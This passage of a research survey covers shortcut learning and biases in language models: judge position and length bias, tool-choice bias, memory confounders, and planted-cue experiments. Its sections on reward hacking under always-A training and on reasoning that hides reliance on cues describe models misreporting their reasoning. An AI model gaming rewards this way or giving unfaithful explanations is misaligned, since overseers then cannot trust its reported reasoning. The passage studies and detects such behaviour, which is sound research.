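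The share of verdicts that flip when the two answers are swapped is not enough to show that a judge prefers one position. A judge choosing at random would pick the same position both times in half of all pairs, with the first and second positions picked equally often. A judge with a preference would pick one position both times in more pairs than the other.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured both shares in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with each summary kept to about 10% of its article's length. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a judge picked the same position in both orders.

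| Judge | Article before: first twice | Article before: second twice | Article after: first twice | Article after: second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge more often chose the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1's preference reversed when the article moved, so a fixed bias towards the first position can't explain it. GPT-OSS-120b split evenly between the two positions when the article came at the end, but this could be mostly random error.

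Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. The evidence is indirect, because the pairs with flipped verdicts were barely more alike than the others. The flip rates also come from unusually close comparisons, so an easier set would probably produce fewer flips.

Allowing the judge to declare a tie made its verdicts less consistent in six of the eight cases. The judge did better when it assessed four qualities separately, wrote an analysis of each summary first, and declared ties where it found no difference. Compared with separate assessment alone, adding ties and written analysis cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judge then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called most of the rest a tie.

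Order bias distorts a ranking of models less than these rates might suggest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that account for most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking. The four judges in the *Guardian* study ranked the summarizing models similarly, although they often disagreed about individual pairs. Randomizing the order also prevents a judge's preference for one position from consistently helping one model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five responses at a time, a response's chance of being ranked first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position.

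### Newer judges and decision models

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 and 2026 with eight typed decision models. Decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which made them 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges. All eight changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places, while the 2026 judges hardly did. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone also lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

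The direction of the bias varies between judges and studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose whichever response came second in 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908. These counts show the direction of the bias but not how often it occurs.

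Label bias can look like position bias in judges too. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the two by swapping labels and positions independently. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a model chooses a text that comes first and has the label A. The subscripts $L$, $P$ and $LP$ mean that the experimenters swapped the labels, the positions or both. The advantage of the first position is then

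$$d_{\text{first}} = \frac{p_0 + p_L - p_P - p_{LP}}{2}.$$

Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026, favored the second position by 6.1 percentage points when judging summaries. Clef Flash, another decision model, had almost no position effect, but it favored the label A by 8.6 points when judging jokes and the label B by 8.2 points when judging summaries. Perplexity Decider changed its choice of the funnier text in 40% of pairs when the experimenters switched which text they said 80% of readers had preferred.

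A model may also change its answer when nothing in the prompt changes. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, measured this on 1,700 exam questions with four to 32 options. They tested two versions of Jev, 12 models built to imitate it and six generative models, mostly at low reasoning effort. Each model answered every question eight times in the original order and in eight different orders. The share of questions on which Jev changed its answer was about 26 percentage points higher when the order varied than when it stayed the same. For the generative models, the difference was 2.1 to 7.2 points. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answer on 51.1% of questions when the order varied and on 46.3% when it didn't. A swap test without repeats would count much of this randomness as order bias.

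Jev 1.14's accuracy varied by less than two points between orders of the answer options, which hid most of the changes in its individual answers. Reversing the options made it lose 113 correct answers and gain 120 others. Over all eight orders, it failed at least once on 28% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 11% for GPT-6.1-sol. The models differ in training, design and interface, so the comparison does not show why Jev is more sensitive to order.

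### Length bias in judges and reward models

Judges also tend to favor longer responses. Before Zarei and colleagues limited the length of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. With the limit, the average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%. These results don't prove that the judges favored length itself, because a longer summary can contain more facts and the revisions also changed the content. The preference was weaker in *Democratic Preference Alignment*, where the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons.

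Length bias matters more when it enters training. A reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training, learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If the longer response usually won, the reward model can learn to reward length, and the chatbot can then raise its score by writing more. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier findings that people also rate longer summaries more highly, and work by Singhal and others in which length alone strongly affected preference judgments. These findings make the shortcut likely but do not show that a particular reward model has learned it.

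### Where models put the right answer

When a model writes a multiple-choice question, it also decides where to put the correct answer. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write four-option questions on school subjects and on BBC news articles. They measured bias as

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{4}\right|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of correct answers in position $i$. An even spread scores 0, and putting every answer in the same position scores 1.5. If 40% of the answers were A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, the score would be 0.4.

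All ten models placed answers unevenly across positions A to D. Llama models favored A on the school subjects, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models used B and C most. Nearly all the models used D too rarely. The table compares models from the same family with and without training for reasoning.

| Model | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.89 |
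| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The reasoning versions did better in three of the four comparisons, but all remained strongly biased. Results were more encouraging for answering questions, where reasoning often made accuracy more even across positions. Working out the right answer helps a model choose between options, but gives it no reason to place that answer in a particular position when writing a question.

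When told to balance the answers, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro showed close to zero bias on the news articles, although smaller models still struggled. Removing the option letters increased the bias, with DeepSeek-Reasoner putting the correct answer first 55% of the time, up from 29%. A program can avoid the problem by shuffling the options after the model writes them, unless an option such as "all of the above" depends on its position.

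Tang and colleagues also found signs that the answer's position is partly determined before a model writes the options. A small classifier could predict the position better than chance from the model's internal activations as it wrote the question. In Llama-3.2-3B, they added the average difference between activations for B answers and A answers to the model's activations. This moved up to 22% of answers from A to B, while random changes of the same size moved about 8% to 10%. The activations therefore influence the answer's position, but the intervention sometimes changed the question as well.

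### Choosing between equivalent tools

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using outside tools, such as a translation or weather service. When several services can do the same job, an agent's preference for one can send most of the business to that provider. For *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five equivalent tools and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models each handled every request five times, with the tool list rotated so that each tool came first once.

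The study measures how far a model's choices depart from an even split between the $K$ tools in a group:

$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of choices that go to tool $i$. The same formula applied to places in the list gives $\delta_{\text{position}}$, and the combined score is the average of the two.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
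|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

These scores indicate more bias than they seem to, because even a model that always chose the same tool would get a combined score of only 0.4. Its tool bias would be 0.8, but its position bias would be 0 because the list rotates. A model that always chose the first tool would have the reverse biases and the same combined score. In practice, models relied more on position when no tool in the group stood out.

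Counting choices shows that models treat providers unequally but not why, so Blankenstein and colleagues changed possible causes directly. Scrambling the tools' descriptions and parameter details redistributed about 45% of Gemini's choices, while changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. They also further trained Qwen3-8B on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service. The model then chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below an even share of 20%. Exposure in training can therefore increase a model's preference for a tool, but it doesn't fully explain why some tools dominate.

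Their remedy takes the final choice away from the agent. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, picks out the tools that can do the job, and a program then chooses one at random. This reduced the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. The filter almost never let through an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is a good standard only if the tools are equally good, which matching descriptions don't guarantee. One weather service remained underused even with the remedy, possibly because the model had trouble operating it.

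### Spurious correlations in agent memory

Some agents store records of past tasks and retrieve those that seem relevant to a new one. A misleading record can affect many later tasks, and the agent may store its own mistakes as further evidence. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent doing household chores in a simulator. On heating tasks, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is the right action. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions it, whatever the task.

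The type of task is a *confounder* in this example, because it influences both which records the agent retrieves and which action is right. The study also covers unrecorded confounders, such as a user's unstated preference, and collider bias, in which the rule for what to store creates a correlation. For example, if an agent stored only records that were either detailed or successful, the less detailed records in its memory would all be successful, even if detail had no effect on success.

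The researchers searched four sets of agent tasks for such correlations and built test cases to trigger them. On the household tasks, adding a memory system called AriGraph raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on ordinary cases from 51.9% to 86.2%. The model's rate of spurious reasoning also rose, from 10.6% to 52.7% with recorded confounders and from 7.3% to 77.4% with unrecorded ones. Some increase is expected because an agent without memory has no misleading records to retrieve. Because the researchers designed the cases to mislead, the rates do not measure how often deployed agents make such mistakes.

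Their remedy, CAMEL, changes the numerical vectors that a memory system uses to find relevant records. Records from the same step of a task share a context, such as being at the countertop. CAMEL estimates this context by averaging their vectors and subtracts it from each one:

$$\tilde{h}_m = h_m - \mu^{(s)},$$

where $h_m$ is the vector for record $m$ and $\mu^{(s)}$ is the running average for step $s$. To limit collider bias, it decides whether to store a record by its similarity to existing ones, regardless of whether the action succeeded. When the agent later searches its memory, CAMEL also moves down records whose relevance depends on features that vary mainly between steps.

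CAMEL raised accuracy on the household tasks from 83.4% to 91.0% when used with Llama 4 and a memory system called G-Memory. Spurious reasoning fell from 41.9% to 22.9% with recorded confounders and from 57.6% to 38.3% with unrecorded ones. The method assumes that the context shared within a step is mostly a distraction, so it could remove useful information in tasks where the right action depends on the agent's location.

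## Evidence from shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers who test a finished model rarely know which correlations its training data contained, so they must infer a shortcut from wrong answers that may have other causes. They can avoid this problem by creating the correlation themselves. They choose a cue that is irrelevant to the task, attach it to one answer in the demonstrations or the training data, and test the model on questions where the cue points to a wrong answer. They also run the test using the same demonstrations or training data without the correlation. If the model fails only when the correlation was present, they know that the correlation caused the failure.

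Planting shortcuts has the drawback of making the data artificial. Planted cues often predict the answer perfectly, whereas natural cues tend to be weaker and harder to separate from the meaning of the text. These experiments therefore show how a correlation can affect a model, but not how often ordinary data have that effect.

### Cues in the demonstrations

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in prompts with four demonstrations. In a film-review task, they added the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to the end of every demonstration with one of the two labels, then added the same text to test reviews with the opposite label. On one set of reviews, adding "movie" lowered GPT-2-large's accuracy from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

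The added text did little harm unless it appeared in both the demonstrations and the test reviews. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the cue was only in the demonstrations, and by less than 4 when it was only in the test reviews. The models had therefore learned the link between cue and label from the prompt. A single cue was enough to teach it, and in prompts with eight demonstrations, one cue did more damage than four. Biblical or Shakespearean English also worked as a cue. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews did not protect the models.

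Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for four sizes of the open model OPT on three tasks. In the director task, the model had to pick out a film director's name. The demonstrations had a cue on both sides of that name, but the test questions had it around an actor's name instead.

| Model | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, word | Product reviews, sentence | Director's name, word |
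|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 3.8 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

When two more datasets are included, the largest model's performance dropped the most in six of eight classification comparisons, but the drop did not grow steadily with model size in any of them. In the director task, performance dropped less for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones. The evidence that size makes the problem worse therefore comes mostly from one 13-billion-parameter model on one type of task.

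The position of the answer can also be a cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the answer was always A. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then wrote detailed arguments for A even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, according to Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that the models' arguments never mentioned the reordering, so a reader would see an ordinary mistake about the subject of the question.

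Reasoning models acknowledge a shortcut somewhat more often when the cue is visible in the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, placed a black square beside the right option in every demonstration and beside a possibly wrong option in the test question. Among cases where the square changed the model's answer, they counted how often the written reasoning acknowledged its influence. The rates were 17%, 25% and 35% for reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google, and 3% for the best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one of the more explicit cases, the Google model wrote that its own calculation favoured A but that it had to pick the marked option. When the cue was instead a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time.

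*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) repeated the test of the always-first pattern on newer models, including o4-mini and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models rarely mentioned the pattern when it influenced their answers. The reasoning models mentioned marked answers and cultural references more often than the non-reasoning models did. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it looks reasonable, and that following a marked answer is easier to justify than always choosing the first option. They had only indirect access to the reasoning of o4-mini and Gemini, so they may have missed some mentions of these cues.

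### Cues in fine-tuning data

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns during fine-tuning to associate a subject area with a sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech). For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. The statements followed a different pattern for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They then asked for the same facts in altered sentences. The table gives the percentage of facts that the instruction-tuned versions completed correctly.

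| Model | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Usual pattern, antonyms | Usual pattern, random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 93 | 42 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92 | 51 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94 | 40 | 93 | 13 | 84 |

Each model's accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a sentence used another subject's pattern, and neither size nor instruction tuning prevented the drop. The models also gave the trained answer almost as often when antonyms changed a sentence's meaning. But the pattern alone was not enough, since accuracy fell sharply when random words filled it.

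The design probably exaggerates the problem. The statements use neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid giving away the subject. Many things are associated with Paris. During training, only the name itself and the sentence pattern showed which one a statement was about, so a model that relied on the pattern was using the information it had.

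Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. On a sentiment task with synonyms swapped in, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% with familiar sentence patterns to 48% with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had answered wrongly. A prompt that failed will often fail again when lightly reworded, whatever the reason, so part of this gap comes from how they sorted the patterns. OLMo-2 was also the only model they knew had been trained on the data in question. In a case study, they also report that unfamiliar sentence patterns can make models less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

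Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer the better of two responses, and KTO, a related method, also learns from judgments of good and bad responses. They trained 162 models by applying each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine datasets with a planted cue in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with the cue in 10% of examples and then in 90%.

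| Task and planted cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths: right solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Documents: right answers contain a keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
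| Documents: answers come late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO scored higher on maths, and SFT scored higher on most document tasks, but these differences already existed at 10%, so they mainly reflect how well each method suits the task. SFT was the least robust method on document tasks, with the two largest drops in the table from 10% to 90%, while DPO's scores hardly changed. Two more instruction tasks are uninformative because nearly every model failed them at both levels.

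Several of the cues did no measurable harm, but a model may still have learned them. An answer with an unnecessary date can still be right, so a model could learn to insert dates without losing accuracy. The cues that changed the answer itself did the most damage. A model that has learned to reply "no answer" will be wrong whenever the passage contains an answer. Every training set contained some cues, so these figures leave out any harm that the first 10% did.

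### Rewarding a model when the answer is always A

In supervised training the model is shown the right response, while in reinforcement learning it generates its own responses and training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. A shortcut that earns the same reward as doing the task as intended can therefore become more common even if the data contains no example of it. Mishra and colleagues demonstrated this with about the simplest cue possible.

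The researchers turned school maths problems from GSM8K into four-option questions, with wrong options that imitated common mistakes, and kept 1,266 for training. In one version the right answers were spread over the four letters, and in the other the right answer was always A. Everything else was identical, and every label was correct. The models received one reward for choosing the right letter and another for using the required format, but none for the quality of their reasoning or for whether it agreed with the chosen letter. After training, all models answered 135 new questions with the right answers shuffled among the letters.

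Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the shuffled questions fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled answers, but 26% after training on questions whose answer was always A, when it chose A 99% of the time. Both low scores are close to the 25% that a model gets by always choosing one letter. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and seldom chose A when it was wrong. The susceptible models shifted towards A during training, so their preference for it is not the ordinary position bias that models show without such training.

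Despite Llama's accuracy of 0.31, the written reasoning often shows that the model could still do the arithmetic. In one problem, juice box A costs $4, box B costs $5 more than A, and box C costs $7 more than A. Asked how much more C costs than B, a trained Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues call this mismatch between correct reasoning and a wrong choice *reasoning-answer decoupling*.

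They measured decoupling in two ways. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table shows the percentage of test questions with decoupling. "Recovered" models were trained on A alone, then for 200 more steps on shuffled answers.

| Model | Shuffled training (judge) | Always A (judge) | Always A (number check) | Recovered (judge) |
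|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 28.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 19.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14.1 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.3 | 22.0 | 6.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 15.6 | 11.1 |

A model that always chooses A can show decoupling on only about three quarters of the questions, because A is right on the rest. By the judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B came close to that limit, so it had kept nearly all of its ability but did not use it when choosing. The number check gives a much lower figure for the same model. The judge may overcount, since it also found decoupling in 21.7% of the smallest Qwen model's answers after ordinary training, compared with 1.5% by the number check. By both measures, the rate rose sharply in the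 middle-sized models. The smallest models produced little correct reasoning to begin with, and the largest Qwen models had not learned the shortcut.

The order of training may have encouraged this split between reasoning and answer. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, the letter and then the reasoning in the second, and the reasoning and then the letter in the third. A model could therefore have learned to answer A before it was ever rewarded for an answer that followed its reasoning. But the split also occurs without this training. Balasubramanian and colleagues found vision-language models that reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to the option favoured by a cue.

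The preference for A spread to questions unlike the training problems. On 50 MMLU questions, on subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, up from 27%. That set is small, but a second test shows more clearly that the model had learned to prefer the answer's position rather than its content. Asked to choose between a career of honest work and one of killing for money, the same model picked the violent career in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A and in none when it was option B.

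Recovery training worked unevenly. Qwen2.5-3B's decoupling almost disappeared, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's remained at 25.4%, and that model still chose the violent career 70% of the time when it was option A. On the MMLU questions, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, and two Llama 3.2-3B runs did so 76% and 72% of the time. A developer who checked only the maths questions could conclude too early that a model had recovered. Checking the original training data would not have revealed the problem either, because no single example was wrong.

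### Cues that trigger a tool

An agent trained by reinforcement learning also learns which tools to use, and a shortcut there can leave the final answer untouched. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which call for a web search, and 500 maths questions, which call for Python code. In each run they added one cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag imitating an entry in a web index. They then put the cue on maths questions and measured

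$$\Delta = \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid \text{question with cue}) - \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid \text{question}),$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed rate of search calls.

The web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the extra searches. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate on the same problems by only 9.5 points, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

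The reverse experiment had little effect. Yang and colleagues added code-like cues to the maths questions, but this did not produce a comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. They note that during training the agent improved greatly on factual questions, from about 45% to 75%, and hardly at all on maths. In their view, an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only if it is learning to use that tool well.

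To check whether the wording of the cues explained the difference, the researchers swapped the cues between the two tasks. Search-like cues on the maths questions produced no shortcut, which fits their view. But code-like cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent was learning that task well. So competence alone was not enough to produce a shortcut, and the cue's meaning also had to suit the tool. The role of competence remains a plausible guess, because there were only two tasks and they differ in many ways besides how well the agent learned them.

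*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality. Some models saw cues in training that directly described the quality and matched the human ratings. Reversing these cues at test time cut the rank correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings from about 0.88 to about zero. The correlation fell much less when the cue was an arbitrary letter. Models trained with the same cues assigned at random learned to ignore them almost completely, so the mere presence of the cues did not cause the drop.

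The strength of the correlation also mattered. The formatting instruction increased searches on harder maths problems by 21.7 points when it always accompanied factual questions, by 11.7 points at 80% and by zero at 70%. Yang and colleagues describe this as a threshold. Its exact location is uncertain, because they tested one cue with one training run per level, and the increase at 50% was 2.1 points. If a similar threshold holds generally, many of the weak correlations in real data would not produce this kind of shortcut.

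They also tried a remedy that rewards the choice of tool as well as the answer. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for every unnecessary one, half the reward for a right answer. Searches on maths questions fell to almost zero with or without the cue, and accuracy held up. The published figures for this remedy cover only maths, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it should.

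### Early commitment as a sign of a shortcut

Even when a model's written reasoning doesn't show that it used a shortcut, its probabilities may. A model that works out an answer should give that answer a higher probability as it reasons, while one that takes the answer from a cue can give it a high probability from the start. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

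The experiments used three kinds of shortcut for maths and code problems. In the first, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In the second, the training prompts contained the right answer in hidden form, for example as the question number. In the third, the program that checked maths answers for the reward also accepted any multiple of five. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the cue or the faulty checker but failed without it.

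To follow a model's certainty, they stopped its reasoning after each step, made it begin its answer and looked at the probabilities of the next token. Their measure is the negative entropy,

$$C = \sum_{i} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If the model gives one token all the probability, $C$ is zero. If it splits the probability evenly between four tokens, $C$ is about −1.39. A model that commits early has a high $C$ from the first steps, and the area under the curve of $C$ over the whole response sums this up in one number. The method needs no answer key, but it does need access to the model's probabilities.

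For hidden answers in maths problems, this number separated shortcuts from honest solutions well. A random shortcut response scored higher than a random honest one 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. On code problems the figure was only 69% to 77%, perhaps because longer answers make it harder to judge commitment from the first token. Using GPT-4o to check the reasoning for signs of a shortcut worked less well in nearly every setting.

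Early certainty does not prove that a model is using a shortcut, because the model may also be certain early when a question is easy or when it has memorised the answer. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem of easy questions by keeping only difficult maths questions, which a deployed system could not do. They also used labelled examples of shortcuts to choose the cut-off score for detecting one, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have such examples.

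One of their examples resembles the decoupling in the always-A experiment. A model trained with the faulty checker was asked for the constant term of an algebraic expression. It correctly found the two parts, 1 and 15, and wrote that it would add them, but then answered 15, a multiple of five, instead of 16.

### What planted cues show about model size

In these studies, larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable to shortcuts. Tang and colleagues found that the largest OPT model was usually the most vulnerable on classification tasks, but that larger models did better at extracting names. In the OLMo-2 experiment, the 1- and 13-billion-parameter models lost about the same amount of performance when the sentence pattern changed. Shuieh and colleagues thought that larger models might be more robust but called their evidence inconclusive. When 90% of the chosen responses were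 "no answer", the 70-billion-parameter Llama did best of the three sizes after KTO, with 31%, and worst after SFT, with 7%. Among the models trained on A alone, large Qwen2.5 models resisted, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, although it is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, which did.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the cue reaches the model. A cue in the demonstrations affects only a model that can learn from demonstrations, which larger models generally do better. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that large models follow flipped labels more readily. In reinforcement learning, a model that can already solve the problems earns its reward without the cue, so training is less likely to strengthen the shortcut. However, Mishra and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy before training is not enough to predict whether it will learn the shortcut.

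Yang and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since their agent formed a shortcut on the task it learned best. But the two shortcuts differ. Choosing A replaces solving the problem, so it is most useful to a model that can't solve it. The web-index tag accompanied searches that the agent was rightly learning to make, and the agent came to treat it as another reason to search. Greater ability could therefore protect a model from shortcuts that replace a skill but not from those it learns alongside one. Testing this would require training several sizes of one model on both kinds of cue, and Yang and colleagues trained only one size.

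## Theory: why training and architecture favour shortcuts

Experiments with planted cues show that a correlation in the training data can cause a shortcut, but they don't explain why a model learns the cue when the intended rule would fit the data better. Theorists attribute many shortcuts to the way training adjusts a model's weights, and part of position bias to the transformer's design.

### Why training finds the shortcut first

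Developers train most neural networks by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means adjusting the weights to make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write this average as

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i; W)\big),$$

where $f(x_i; W)$ is the output for example $x_i$ of a model with weights $W$, $y_i$ is the right label, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the right label more probability. Learning to predict the next token is a case of this, with the next token as the label. Nothing in the average depends on how the model reached its answer.

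Gradient descent lowers the average in steps. Each step changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which changing that weight would lower the loss. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show what follows. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature always equals $y$. The shortcut has size 3, and its sign matches $y$ in 95% of examples. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each label a probability of one half, and the first gradients are

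$$g_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5, \qquad g_{\text{shortcut}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\cdot(0.95 - 0.05) = 1.35.$$

The model learns the shortcut 2.7 times as fast as the core feature, although only the core feature always predicts the right label. If the first step adds these gradients to the weights in full, the score in favour of the right label is $0.5 + 3 \times 1.35 = 4.55$ on an ordinary example and $0.5 - 4.05 = -3.55$ on an exception. After one step, the model is right on 95% of the examples and confidently wrong on the other 5%.

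Fazla and Hashemi give the general condition. If the features have strengths $\beta_s$ (shortcut) and $\beta_c$ (core), and the shortcut matches the label in a share $\alpha$ of examples, the model learns the shortcut first when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

With a strength of 3 against 1, any match rate above two thirds is enough. They prove the result in an approximation for extremely wide networks, where the early loss on the exceptions is worse than that of a coin flip. They also saw the pattern in ResNet50, an image network they trained to tell water birds from land birds. Its response to the background grew much faster than its response to the bird.

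### How early success slows other learning

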